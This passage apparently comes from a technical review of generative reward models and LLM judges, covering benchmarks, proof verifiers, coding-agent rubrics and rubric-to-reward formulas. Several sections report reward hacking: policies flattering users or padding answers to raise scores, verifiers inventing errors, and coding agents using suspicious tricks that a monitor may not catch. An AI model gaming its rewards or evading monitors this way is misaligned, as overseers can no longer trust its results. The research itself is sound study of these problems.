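A single judgement averaged 69.9 across the benchmarks when the model always chose its most likely next word. Summing 32 judgements raised the score to 71.0, and filtering them as well raised it to 72.8. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 71.3, so voting without filtering did not beat it. Liu and colleagues measure the gain from voting against a single randomly sampled judgement, which scored 67.9. That makes the gain about three points, but about two of those points only offset the loss from random sampling.

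Scalar models remained better at recognising answers that were checkably correct. On the benchmark that tests this, a scalar model with the same base and compatible training data scored 66.7, against 59.8 for a single judgement by DeepSeek-GRM and 63.2 for filtered votes. The same scalar model did much worse on another benchmark, scoring 57.9 against DeepSeek-GRM's 69.0. Liu and colleagues mainly claim that the generative judge performs more evenly across benchmarks. They left training policies on its scores to future work, so their results concern only judging.

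A judge that writes its criteria after reading a response can hold each response to a different standard. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had the judge write criteria from the prompt alone and then score every response against the same list. They first tried this on Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, without training it. Compared with direct scoring, fixed criteria added 0.6 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, 3.1 on one with four and 3.2 on one with six. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on about 5,700 preference pairs, with a separate reward for the criteria. This reward was the fraction of comparisons in which the judge, using those criteria, scored the preferred response above the rejected one.

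### What the judge benchmarks measure

The oldest widely used test, RewardBench, gives a judge a good and a bad response to the same prompt and counts how often the good one gets the higher score. Good judges now get about 90%, so the test no longer separates them well. It also rarely exposes a judge that misses small errors or is easily swayed by style, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. RM-Bench tests for both by planting errors in responses and varying how polished the responses look. Researchers now tend to report several benchmarks, and *RM-OPD* (2026) uses eight, with questions on maths, code and safety.

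*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. The judge usually has to find the one good response among four, so guessing gets 25%. Most of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Safety accounts for 450 prompts, and the rest test factual accuracy, following precise instructions, maths, staying on topic and ties. A tie is a question with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a judge should give red and green similar scores.

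| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | scalar | 84.1 | Malik and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Max with fixed criteria | prompted | 79.8 | Hu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted | 79.5 | Malik and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted | 76.5 | Malik and colleagues |
| CE-RM-4B, average of four judgements | trained to write criteria and score | 76.3 | Hu and colleagues |
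| CE-RM-4B, one judgement | trained to write criteria and score | 74.6 | Hu and colleagues |

A small scalar model tops this table, which counts slightly against generative reward models, but its lead varies by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the Skywork model on maths (89.8 against 77.6) but scored lower on staying on topic (80.5 against 98.4) and on safety (88.1 against 96.7). Given Gemini's maths score, DeepSeek-GRM's weakness on checkable answers probably had more to do with that particular judge than with written reasoning.

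More recent results cover mostly small open judges. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested several on RewardBench 2 without the ties subset, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table. UniRRM, with 14 billion parameters, scored highest among the existing open models at 72.7, and CE-RM-4B scored 70.8.

### Why an accurate judge can give poor rewards

A benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how good a policy the judge will train. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training. RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with results in best-of-N selection across 113 reward models. But when Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some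 of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies because they had started from a different model than the policy had. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

A further problem with generative judges is that their verdicts must be converted into numbers. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same human preferences. The generative model was clearly better at ranking responses, but its advantage nearly disappeared when they used the two models to train policies. For the generative model, they used the probability that a response beat a reference response as the reward. The policies scored 31.4 and 30.5 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with a baseline's.

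The trouble, as in Constitutional AI, is that a judge that has just argued for an answer puts nearly all its probability on that answer. A slightly better response and a vastly better one then get almost the same reward. Wang and colleagues dropped the probabilities and counted wins against the other responses in the group:

$$r(x, o_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

The reward for response $o_i$ increases by a fixed scaling factor $\alpha$ for each comparison it wins. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.4 to 36.4. The judge's preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. To break these cycles, the researchers sampled each comparison several times and prioritized the preferences with the most support.

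They also tried comparing each response with a set of "anchor" responses written by a fixed reference model. With a larger judge and eight votes per comparison, this scored 41.3 on AlpacaEval 2, against 35.8 for probabilities and 33.2 for a scalar model. Scores on maths problems with fixed answers also rose, from 41.2 with probabilities to 48.6. They present anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, but 16 responses and eight anchors take 128 comparisons, more than the 120 for every pair in the group. Anchors reduce the number only with larger groups or fewer anchors. A more convincing advantage is that the anchors stay fixed as the policy changes.

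Counting wins within a group also doesn't fully capture how much better one response is than another, although Wang and colleagues argue that the counts reflect this. If the judge ranks 16 responses consistently, the responses get 15 wins, 14 wins and so on down to zero, whether they are nearly identical or very different. Counting wins against anchors should work better, because two similar responses can beat the same number of anchors.

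Hu and colleagues think the gap between how judges perform on benchmarks and in training comes partly from the field's reliance on pairwise judges and from inconsistent criteria. They report that CE-RM, which scores one response at a time, improved policies more consistently than other judges in GRPO training.

A judge can also be right for bad reasons. With only two responses to choose from, a worthless critique still leads to the correct verdict about half the time, and training that checks only the verdict then reinforces the critique. Lucky guesses are much rarer in maths, where there are so many possible wrong answers. Li and colleagues addressed this with 12,000 comparisons for which people had written critiques. One helper model learned from these to list the points a good critique should make. Another checked whether the judge's critique covered each point, missed it or got it wrong.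 A correct verdict earned 1 plus a bonus proportional to

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$ is the number of points covered correctly, $u$ the number missed and $e$ the number wrong. A wrong verdict earned nothing, however good the critique. The helpers then did the same for 48,000 comparisons that came with no human critique. Without the bonus, 26% of the judge's correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, and with it 17% did, according to GPT-5.5, which compared them with critiques by people.

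Unlike Liu and colleagues, they also trained policies. On a test of following exact instructions, the starting policy scored 84.8. It scored 83.7 after training with a judge that had learned only from verdicts, and 87.1 after training with the EnGRICH judge. On Arena-Hard, graded by GPT-5.5, the scores were 15.2, 19.2 and 21.4, in the same order. So training with the verdict-only judge made the policy's answers more appealing to another language model, but the policy became, if anything, slightly worse at doing exactly what the user asked.

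The policy also changes during training, while a benchmark stays the same. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this with creative writing. They trained a large reference judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, then trained smaller judges to agree with it. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before choosing, and others answered at once. Each policy wrote two new stories per prompt, and a small judge chose the one to reinforce.

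The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet in seven of eight matched settings, the reference judge gave higher peak ratings to policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning first. Accuracy and policy quality also diverged during the training of a single reasoning judge, where a version saved partway through, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues suspect that the judges learned reasoning that works on stories written by people but fails on those a policy comes to write, though they didn't test this. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were already larger than the policy.

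The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the judges that answered at once were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. The reference judge also answers at once and comes from the same family of models, so it may share the preferences of the judges that did well. When the researchers had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it favoured the policies trained by those judges 42 times, about what chance would give. Highly rated policies could also lack variety. In one run with a judge that answered at once, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line.

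## Judges as a source of reward for mathematics, science and code

In maths and code, programs can already check many answers reliably and with little computation, without a judge. DeepSeek's rule-based reward for R1-Zero gave equal weight to a correct answer and to setting out the reasoning in the required format. The researchers rejected learned reward models for both individual steps and final answers. In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, they describe such models as "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and add that retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

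They had the same problem on general prompts. In the second round of reinforcement learning for the final R1, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Those rewards came from scalar models, so this is weak evidence about judges that reason in writing, and even weaker evidence about judges that can compare a response with a correct answer.

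Rule-based rewards also limited the problems the policy could train on. The training set had 26,000 maths problems, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. The researchers left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. All 22,000 science questions were multiple choice.

DeepSeek-V3 did serve as a judge elsewhere in the process. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled many responses to each reasoning question and kept about 600,000 correct ones as examples for the model to imitate. Rules could check some responses. For others, DeepSeek-V3 read the question, a reference answer and the response, and decided whether the response was correct. If it accepts a wrong response, a bad example enters the training set. But a judge's weaknesses tend to show when a policy trains against it for thousands of steps, which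 doesn't happen here.

### Comparing a response with a reference answer

Comparing a response with a reference answer is much easier than checking it from scratch. Suppose the question is how aspirin helps prevent heart attacks, and the reference answer is that it inhibits platelet aggregation. A string-matching program would reject the response "it stops platelets from clumping together", whereas a judge only has to recognise that the two answers mean the same thing.

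Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used judges of this kind in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* to extend RLVR to subjects such as medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education. They found that only 60.3% of the maths problems in their exam data had a short numerical answer that a rule can verify. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on two datasets. One contained Chinese school maths problems, whose reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the level. The other contained university exam questions in 48 subjects, from which they removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write its own answer.

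The main judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the question, the reference answer and the last step of the response, and answered yes or no without explaining itself. Su and colleagues either turned the verdict into a reward of 1 or 0, or used the judge's confidence:

$$r = \begin{cases} P(\text{yes}) & \text{if the verdict is yes} \\ 1 - P(\text{no}) & \text{if the verdict is no} \end{cases}$$

A response that the judge rejects with a probability of 0.7 still earns a reward of 0.3. This resembles the reward in Generative Verifiers, except that the judge is given the reference answer.

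The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 of the large judge's verdicts. The judged responses came from a policy that was still in training, so the small judge learned from the kind of messy output it would later grade.

| Reward used in training | Maths, % correct | University subjects, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| String matching | 57.2 | 24.2 |
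| 72B judge, yes or no | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| 72B judge, confidence | 62.3 | 30.3 |
| 7B judge, yes or no | 62.5 | 27.3 |
| 7B judge, confidence | 62.2 | 31.2 |

These figures are for REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. Confidence scores helped on the university subjects with REINFORCE and a second algorithm, but not with a third. The small judge's advantage over string matching grew with more data. When Su and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the score on the university subjects fell from 26.2% to 16.9% for the policy trained by string matching, but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% for the one trained with the small judge.

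This is evidence from training, but two features of the study favour the judges. First, the string-matching rule was crude. It gave a reward only if the response contained the reference answer, and few correct responses will repeat a 50-word reference exactly. Second, Qwen2.5-72B graded the final tests, and it had also either supplied the rewards or been used to train the judge that did. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa was above 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but two language models can easily make the same mistakes.

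Qwen2.5-72B, the large judge, answered only 22.6% of the university questions correctly, yet a policy a tenth of its size reached 30.3% after training on its verdicts. The judge could give useful rewards on questions it usually got wrong because experts had written the reference answers, and it only had to recognise a correct answer in different words. It didn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess earned the full reward.

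Rubrics can reward more of a solution than its final answer. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues used them in GRPO training and improved average scores over training on verifiable rewards by 7.0% in maths, 5.4% in physics and 8.4% in chemistry. However, the rubrics also guided the policy toward solutions it might not have found by itself, so the grading may account for only part of the gain.

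### Grading proofs

A reference answer is not much help in grading a proof. If the task is to prove a statement, the conclusion is already in the question, so all the credit is for the steps.

A policy can write its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step, so no judge is needed. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes rewards for the whole proof and for each command in it, so the policy learns where the proof first went wrong. But a person or model first has to translate the problem into Lean, and the policy has to write in Lean too, whereas a judge can grade proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

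Ten months after R1, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), also at DeepSeek, trained *DeepSeekMath-V2* on the kind of proofs that R1's training had left out, this time using a judge to provide the reward.

They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then used GRPO to train a verifier, which reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors and gives a score. It has no reference solution. Its reward was

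$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $s$ is the mathematicians' score, $s'$ is the verifier's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output is in the required form and 0 otherwise. If the verifier gives 0.5 to a worthless proof, it earns 0.5.

The verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors that supposedly justify it. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in judges of everyday requests. To discourage invented errors, the mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed errors exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an analysis full of invented errors received little reward even if its score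 was right.

With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The better analyses are still useful because the model later uses them to repair its proofs.

Next, Shao and colleagues trained a prover, using the verifier's score as the reward. On hard problems the first attempt often fails, so the prover also has to notice when a proof is wrong. It was bad at this. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it add a self-assessment to every proof, and rewarded both parts:

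$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\, R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\, R_{\text{self}})$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the prover predicts that score correctly and the meta-verifier approves of its reasons. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the prover scores it as worthless, but earns nothing if the prover scores it as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

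As the prover improved, its errors became subtler, and mathematicians needed more time to label new proofs to train the verifier. The researchers therefore automated the labelling. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check the errors it reported. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no errors were confirmed, it got a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automated labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

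The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

The contest results depend heavily on selection. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then used the errors it had found to rewrite the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. The results therefore reflect both training on the verifier's rewards and using the verifier to choose among finished proofs.

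First attempts are a better test of the training. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, the model's unrevised proofs scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, but the model's own verifier graded the proofs. None of the experiments compares the prover with the same model trained without the verifier, so it is unclear how much the rewards added. The verifier made this kind of training possible, since no program can grade a proof written in prose.

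*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a newer proof verifier, which also learned from a meta-verifier. It started as a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, and earned rewards for analyses that agreed with those of experts. It reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings do. A majority vote would be more forgiving, but a subtle flaw may show up in only a few of the readings. If each reading has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, eight independent readings have a 94% chance of catching it at least once. The price is that more good proofs fail. With a 2% chance of a false alarm per reading, eight readings would reject 15% of correct proofs. (Readings by the same model aren't really independent, so both effects are probably smaller in practice.)

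On held-out proofs, this verifier scored 82.1 on a version of F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections, and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. The test covered only the checking of finished proofs, so it does not show how well a prover would learn from the verifier's verdicts.

### What a judge can add to software tests

A program can usually check code, but METR's review of AI patches showed how much tests can miss. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites other work in which additional tests exposed faulty programs that had passed the original tests. Tests also give a nearly finished fix the same zero as a hopeless one, and running them requires setting up a working copy of each project.

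A judge can catch some of what tests miss by reading the patch, but if it sees nothing else except the bug report, it may not know how the rest of the project works. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, therefore had an agent look around the project before writing the criteria. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.)

The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could search the repository, open files and run commands. It then wrote a rubric with four groups of criteria. The first covers whether the edits are small and in the right place, and the second whether the patch does what was requested in the bug report. The third rules out cheating and needless disruption, such as weakening the tests, and the fourth covers how the code should behave when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 marked each criterion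 as met or not met, without running any code, and the patch's score was the weighted share of criteria met.

The criteria were more precise when the agent writing them had inspected the repository. For one parser bug, a model given only the bug report wrote a criterion requiring a patch that "targets code paths handling relational operators". The agent had found the relevant code, so its criteria specified the class to change and the method to add.

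To test the rubrics, Raghavendra and colleagues had two open models write 16 patches for each of 500 bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They then used the rubric or a rival method to select one patch per bug, and ran hidden tests to check whether it worked.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B, % fixed | Qwen3-Coder-30B, % fixed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Agent writes tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
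| Agent writes a patch to compare with | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Judge scores each patch directly | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Agent writes a rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubrics closed a bit more than half of the gap between random and perfect choice. They also cost less than tests written by an agent, at about $0.29 per bug against $0.52, including grading all 16 patches. Access to the repository added 4.0 points with Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 with Qwen3-Coder's. Without it, the rubrics did no better on Qwen3-32B's patches than a judge that simply scored each patch.

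The model that wrote the rubric mattered more than the model that applied it. Qwen3-Coder patches chosen using rubrics from the strongest models fixed about 54% of bugs, while those chosen using rubrics from Qwen3-32B fixed about 43%, not far above random choice. Replacing the grader, GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini lowered the share of bugs fixed by less than two points.

Since hidden tests decided what counted as fixed, this experiment gave the rubrics no credit for catching problems that the tests missed. Raghavendra and colleagues checked for such problems separately on 100 of the bugs. Where a patch passed the tests but got a low rubric score, GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, most often because they identified a root cause or edge case that the patch hadn't addressed. It classed the other 46% as not useful, for instance because they required one particular way of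 fixing the bug. These criteria would add noise to the reward if such a rubric supplied it.

All of this evidence comes from choosing among finished patches. Raghavendra and colleagues left training to future work and expected reward hacking to be one difficulty.

### Training coding agents with judges

In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with a judge's help, though by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent proposed three or five actions, such as opening a file, running a command or editing a line, and the judge picked the best one. It used four criteria written by people, which covered following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. An attempt went into the training set of 500 examples only if its patch passed the tests.

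Before training, the agent fixed 28.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Training on attempts selected by tests alone raised the rate to 36.6%. The rate reached 39.3% when the judge had chosen among three actions at each step of the training attempts, and 42.6% when the judge had chosen among five. The trained agents also made slightly fewer avoidable errors, such as trying to open files that don't exist. An agent can often correct such errors later and still pass the tests, so a reward based only on the final result does little to discourage them.

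The judge could see the correct patch, which it couldn't do on new problems, so its choices may have taught the agent where to look as well as how to work. Huang, Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a stronger agent, which fixed 48.0% of the bugs before training, while the judge could fix only 43% by itself. After training with the judge, the agent fixed 50.6%, compared with 46.8% after training with tests alone. This suggests that a weaker model can help train a stronger one, but the difference is 19 bugs out of 500 and could be due to chance.

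In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), an agent writes criteria for judging work on each bug. These cover the coding agent's process as well as its result, including which files should be relevant and whether the agent keeps repeating checks that don't help. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model replaces the test run. It predicts the test results, writes a report and then passes or fails the patch. This avoids having to set up each project, but even a perfect simulation of the tests would miss everything the tests miss.

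In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, first used a judge to check the tasks for reinforcement learning. The judge, an agent, explored each task and decided whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Some tests checked for something unrelated to the request, and others required output that reproduced a typo. Training on the tasks that the judge approved improved results on two coding benchmarks and left a third about the same. Tests still supplied the reward, and the judge removed tasks on which that reward was misleading.

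Tests also check only the final code, so an agent that finds the original fix online scores the same as one that debugs the program. The Qwen Team added a monitor that reviewed all of the agent's actions and penalised suspicious behaviour. An AI reviewer regularly read new attempts to find tricks that the monitor didn't yet cover. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of bugs that the policy fixed without setting off the monitor rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, and the share it "fixed" by suspicious means fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the monitored policy would have looked worse by tests alone. However, the same monitor shaped the training and defined what counted as suspicious, so the 0.6% figure could leave out tricks that the monitor didn't recognise.

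Web pages need a judge because code can run without errors and still produce an ugly page or a menu that doesn't open. The Qwen Team began with a judge that read the code and screenshots and graded them against a checklist of about 26 items. It ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. This low agreement is a problem for training because GRPO compares individual responses.

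They then built a judge that interacts with the page. A model reads the task and plans a list of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, and a program carries them out in a real browser. The judge grades the code and images from a recording of the session against the checklist. Reinforcement learning with this judge as the reward led to higher test scores than training with two judges that couldn't interact with the page. It also kept response length stable, while policies trained with the other two judges wrote more and more code to raise their scores.

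The interactive judge also helped select training examples. The team had a partly trained model produce four versions of each page, used the judge to filter them, and fine-tuned the model on the versions that remained. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

Coding agents can still be trained using tests alone. *CodeMidas*, from September 2026, describes GRPO training in which the reward comes entirely from running synthesised tests, with no reward model or learned verifier.

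## How a rubric becomes a reward

Raghavendra and colleagues needed their coding rubrics only to pick one patch out of 16. Training a policy on a rubric takes more, because GRPO needs one number for each response and a rubric produces a list of separate verdicts. Usually, a person or a model writes weighted criteria for a prompt, the judge answers yes or no to each one for every response, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria marked yes to get each response's reward. Adding up the weights this way can reward a dangerous answer.

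### A worked example

Take the 74-year-old on blood thinners who has banged his head. Suppose the rubric gives +5 for advising an examination today, +3 for naming the danger signs and +2 for asking which drug he takes. A fourth criterion, with a weight of −4, describes a dangerous recommendation, such as taking ibuprofen for the headache, which makes bleeding more likely. A response earns credit for each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids, and the reward is that credit as a share of the total absolute weight:

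$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_{w_j > 0} w_j\, v_j(y) + \sum_{w_j < 0} |w_j|\,(1 - v_j(y))}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j(y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes response $y$ and 0 otherwise. The absolute values of the weights add up to 14.

| Response | Examination today (+5) | Danger signs (+3) | Which drug (+2) | Ibuprofen (−4) | Reward | Advantage |
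|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | 12/14 | +1.00 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10/14 | +0.46 |
| C | yes | no | no | no | 9/14 | +0.20 |
| D | no | no | yes | yes | 2/14 | −1.66 |

B tells a man on blood thinners to take ibuprofen, yet the update makes B more likely. It even reinforces B more than C, which is brief but safe. Over the whole group, training still discourages the ibuprofen advice, since the advantages of B and D add up to about −1.2. But every word of B gets an advantage of +0.46, including the sentence about ibuprofen. The policy could therefore learn to give that advice in otherwise thorough answers, which a family is most likely to trust.

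*RuACT* (2026) counts negative criteria this way. *RAR^2* (2026) gives another common version, in which a violation subtracts its weight and only the positive weights go into the denominator. The four rewards are then 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2. GRPO turns both sets of rewards into the same advantages, because one set is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. The choice matters only if the developer also raises negative rewards to zero. Responses with negative totals then all tie, however bad they are, and B still comes out above average.

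Gunjal and colleagues point out that the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR when there is a single criterion that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this to train on fully and partly checkable tasks in the same GRPO run.

### What each criterion contributes

A little algebra in *CompoWorld* (2026) shows where B's credit comes from. The advantage of response $i$ can be split up by criterion:

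$$A_i = \frac{1}{s} \sum_j |w_j|\,(c_{ij} - \bar{c}_j)$$

$c_{ij}$ is 1 if the response earns credit on criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\bar{c}_j$ is the share of the group that earns it. The group's totals in the example are 12, 10, 9 and 2, and $s$ is their standard deviation, about 3.77. B gains 1.25 from the examination, 1.5 from the danger signs and 1 from the question about the drug, and it loses 2 for the ibuprofen. That leaves 1.75, and dividing by $s$ gives +0.46.

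A criterion has no effect on the update if every response in the group earns credit on it, because $c_{ij}$ and $\bar{c}_j$ are then both 1. The same is true if no response earns credit, because both are then 0. So if no response advises an examination today, which is the most important criterion in the rubric, the policy learns only from the minor ones.

The weights that operate in training therefore differ from those in the rubric, and several methods adjust them as training goes on. *CompoWorld* gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails, and sets a minimum weight so that no criterion disappears. One of the comparison methods in *RuACT* multiplies a weight by up to 1.5, with the largest increase when half the responses meet the criterion. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human weights for evaluation but shifts training towards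 criteria the current policy can still learn.

A sum also loses information. Four yes-or-no verdicts can form 16 patterns, but with these weights they produce only 13 different totals. A response that avoids ibuprofen, names the danger signs and asks about the drug, but never sends the man to a doctor, scores 9/14, the same as C. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with the kind of statistical model that exam designers use. The model estimates the response's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, taking into account how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. A second model predicts both properties from the text of the prompt and the criterion.

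One point in favour of adding up many verdicts is that their errors partly cancel. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, work out by how much. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the error in the total is that of a single criterion divided by

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

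where $W$ is the sum of the weights, all taken as positive. For weights of 5, 3, 2 and 4 this is about 3.6, slightly less than the four that equal weights would give. Errors that the judge makes on every criterion, such as being too easily impressed by a confident tone, don't cancel at all.

### Penalties, caps and vetoes

The obvious remedy for B is a larger penalty. In this group, B falls below C once the penalty exceeds 5, and below the average once it exceeds 7.5. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has the judge set the penalties so that a violation should lower the score by at least as much as an answer could gain by meeting more of the positive criteria. Rubrics usually list many things an answer should contain and few it must avoid, so without larger penalties, answers grow padded and full of errors. In the example, the positive criteria are worth 10 in total, so the penalty would rise from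 4 to as much as 10.

A *cap* limits the reward for any response that makes a serious error, and a *veto* sets it to zero. The table shows the advantages under each rule, with the cap set at 5/14. The last row shows a different remedy, grouping criteria together.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, penalty of 4 | +1.00 | +0.46 | +0.20 | −1.66 |
| Weighted sum, penalty of 10 | +1.11 | −0.21 | +0.62 | −1.53 |
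| Cap of 5/14 for recommending ibuprofen | +1.31 | −0.53 | +0.53 | −1.31 |
| Veto for recommending ibuprofen | +1.26 | −0.98 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
| Criteria grouped in pairs | +0.88 | −0.20 | +0.88 | −1.55 |

Only the veto guarantees that GRPO never reinforces B. Rewards can't go below zero, so a response with a reward of zero can't be above its group's average. A response with a capped reward or a larger penalty can be, if the rest of the group is bad enough. But the veto gives B and D the same advantage, although B is much better, and if every response in the group makes the error, the policy learns nothing from that group. The veto also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, since one false alarm reduces an excellent response's reward to zero.

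*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric rewards, gives safety as the typical criterion with veto power. Developers also use vetoes for less serious matters. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) give a zero to any response that opens by praising the user's question or comments on its own quality, because their policy had learned to raise its score with such phrases. They also limit how much a response can gain by excelling on one dimension. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds up positive and negative criteria separately, and also records whether a response meets every positive criterion and whether it violates any negative one.

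*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts the criteria for a prompt into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's weight only if it satisfies every criterion in that group. The last row of the table applies this to the example, with the examination and the ibuprofen in one group, worth 9, and the danger signs and the question about the drug in another, worth 5. B loses the whole first group and falls below average, but A no longer beats C, because naming the danger signs earns nothing unless the response also asks about the drug. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the response contains.

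The researchers first measured how small edits to medical answers changed the reward. With a weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test did not lower it. With groups and failure clauses, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points, deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 2.2, and adding the needless test lowered it by 5.8.

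They then trained 4-billion-parameter policies with each kind of reward and tested them on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. They scored the responses on the detailed criteria for each conversation and, separately, on broader criteria, held out of training, about whether the response made the right decision for the user.

| Policy | Detailed criteria | Right decision |
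|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups and failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores, and a different model had supplied the rewards in training. Grouping the criteria improved both scores over the weighted sum, but the policy was still much worse at making the right decision than before training. In science, the grouped reward did slightly worse than the sum on both tests. Credit in one group can still make up for failure in another. No way of combining verdicts helps if the policy has learned to make the judge give wrong ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem.

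### Rubrics as Rewards: medicine and science

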